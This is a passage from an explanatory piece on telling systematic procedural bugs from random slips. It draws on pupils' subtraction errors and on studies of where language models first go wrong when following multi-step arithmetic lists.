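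The most direct protection is to test the rule on problems that weren't used to find it. Brown and colleagues did this in 1977 with the pupil who never reset his carry. After showing five of his sums, they asked the reader to predict his answers to two more. If the diagnosis is right, he will answer 1361 to 446 + 815 and 700 to 201 + 399, each 100 too high. Because pupils can switch from one bug to another, it is safer to give them the new problems on the same day. The timing doesn't matter for a network whose weights are fixed.

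A whole catalogue can be tested in a similar way. If it merely fitted noise, each new group of pupils would require many new entries. After several thousand tests, Brown and VanLehn were finding only a few new bugs. The rules for the Collatz models also do well on this test, since the same kind of rule worked in dozens of separately trained models. These rules have very few adjustable parameters. For base 27, four limits on the number of halvings account for more than 20,000 wrong answers.

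Penalizing each added rule also helps. One common way is to count bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one bug from a list of 76 adds about 6.2 bits to the description of the errors. If an accidental match has a chance of 1 in 20, each wrong answer that the bug reproduces removes about 4.3 bits. A bug must therefore reproduce at least two errors to shorten the description, and with two it shortens it by 2.4 bits. In VanLehn's example, the equal-digits bug reproduces two errors but needs an exception for the leftmost column. If there were six or more equally plausible exceptions, specifying this one would cancel the 2.4-bit reduction. A longer test would soon show whether the bug was real.

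Brown and VanLehn's solution was to restrict which bugs could enter the catalogue. They wanted a theory that generated every bug pupils had and no *star-bugs*, procedures so absurd that experts agree no pupil would follow them. Their program removed each part of the correct procedure in turn, patched the gaps with a fixed set of repairs, and compared the answers with the known bugs. This is harder for networks because nobody has a comparable sense of which faulty procedures are absurd for a transformer.

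### Finding the first error

All of these methods can go wrong if most of the errors result from an earlier one. In the example below, a model receives the starting numbers $S_1=6$ and $S_2=2$ and a list of steps, and it makes one mistake.

| Step | Right value | Model's value | Compared with the right value | Compared with the model's own earlier values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_3=S_1+S_2$ | 8 | 8 | Right | Right |
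| $S_4=S_3-S_2$ | 6 | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |
| $S_5=S_4\div S_2$ | 3 | 2 | Wrong | Right |
| $S_6=S_5\times S_3$ | 24 | 16 | Wrong | Right |
| $S_7=S_6-S_4$ | 18 | 12 | Wrong | Right |

The model did four of the five steps correctly, but four of the five values are wrong because the mistake in $S_4$ carried forward. The last three values are all two thirds of what they should be. That factor comes from the rest of the list, and the same mistake would leave a different pattern with a different list. Someone who saw only the wrong values might look for a bug that multiplies by two thirds.

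In a 2023 study of language models on multi-step problems, Dziri and colleagues separated local errors, where a model had the right inputs for a step and still got it wrong, from errors inherited from earlier steps. Only local errors are evidence of a faulty rule.

In May 2026, Panda and colleagues applied the same idea to models following lists of arithmetic steps. They checked each value against the model's own earlier values, as in the last column of the table, and looked for the first step that failed. In the main results, ten models that usually showed their working completed an average of 88.8% of a 5-step list before their first error, but only 28.4% of a 95-step list.

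The drop sounds as if the models became much worse at each step, but it need not mean that. With a constant step error rate of 3.9%, a model would on average complete 89% of a 5-step list and 25% of a 95-step list before its first error. A longer list simply has more left to do when the error comes. (The average over ten models of different ability would also fall more slowly than this, so the comparison is only approximate.)

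### What goes wrong first

Panda and colleagues then sorted the first errors by type. In one set of lists, they varied how far back the model might have to look for a value. At a *look-back* of 1, every step uses the previous result and $S_2$. At a look-back of 7, a step may use any of the last seven results. The table covers lists that mix all four arithmetic operations.

| | Look-back 1 | Look-back 2 | Look-back 7 |
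|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with every step correct | 27.2% | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| *First errors, by type:* | | | |
| Arithmetic | 64.7% | 60.5% | 63.2% |
| Wrong value fetched | 14.8% | 22.5% | 23.6% |
| Step skipped | 7.6% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| Wrong operation | 6.2% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Working ends early | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Values in the wrong order | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The model fetched the wrong value much more often once it had a choice of values, and only slightly more often after that. So the difficulty may come more from choosing between values than from reaching far back. Wrong or swapped values and skipped steps together also rose with list length, from 22.5% of first errors in 5-step lists to 36.3% in 95-step lists.

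These categories also form a small catalogue, so accidental matches can occur here too. In the worked example, the model wrote 4 for 8 − 2, which could be a subtraction error or a division, since 8 ÷ 2 is also 4. Panda and colleagues counted an error as arithmetic only if it fitted no other category. When the numbers are small and whole, a subtraction mistake may happen to equal the result for another pair of earlier values. A longer list has more such pairs, which could explain some of the rise in wrong values. Accidental matches should be rarer with the three-decimal numbers they used in most of their data.

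Many of the arithmetic errors came only from rounding. Panda and colleagues ordinarily accepted a value within 0.1% of the correct one. When they widened the tolerance to 1%, the share of the list that Magistral Small completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%. A rule could exactly reproduce the answers of a model that consistently rounds too early, but the stricter standard puts those errors in the same category as random miscalculations.

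The written working can also be misleading. For seven of the ten models, 12% to 20% of solutions contained a wrong step but still ended in the right answer. The check used the first value a model wrote for each variable, so it may have missed later corrections. Some models may also have reached the answer by a route they did not write down. For 95-step lists, 43.1% of the incorrect answers contained no readable final answer, so there was no number for a rule to reproduce.

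Panda and colleagues measured these failures without proposing a mechanism, so the fetching errors could be slips or a bug. One test would be to take only the first errors in which a model used the wrong value and record which value it used instead. If the model always used the most recent result, a one-line rule would reproduce those errors, and researchers could test that rule on new lists. If it used a different value each time, slips would be the better explanation.
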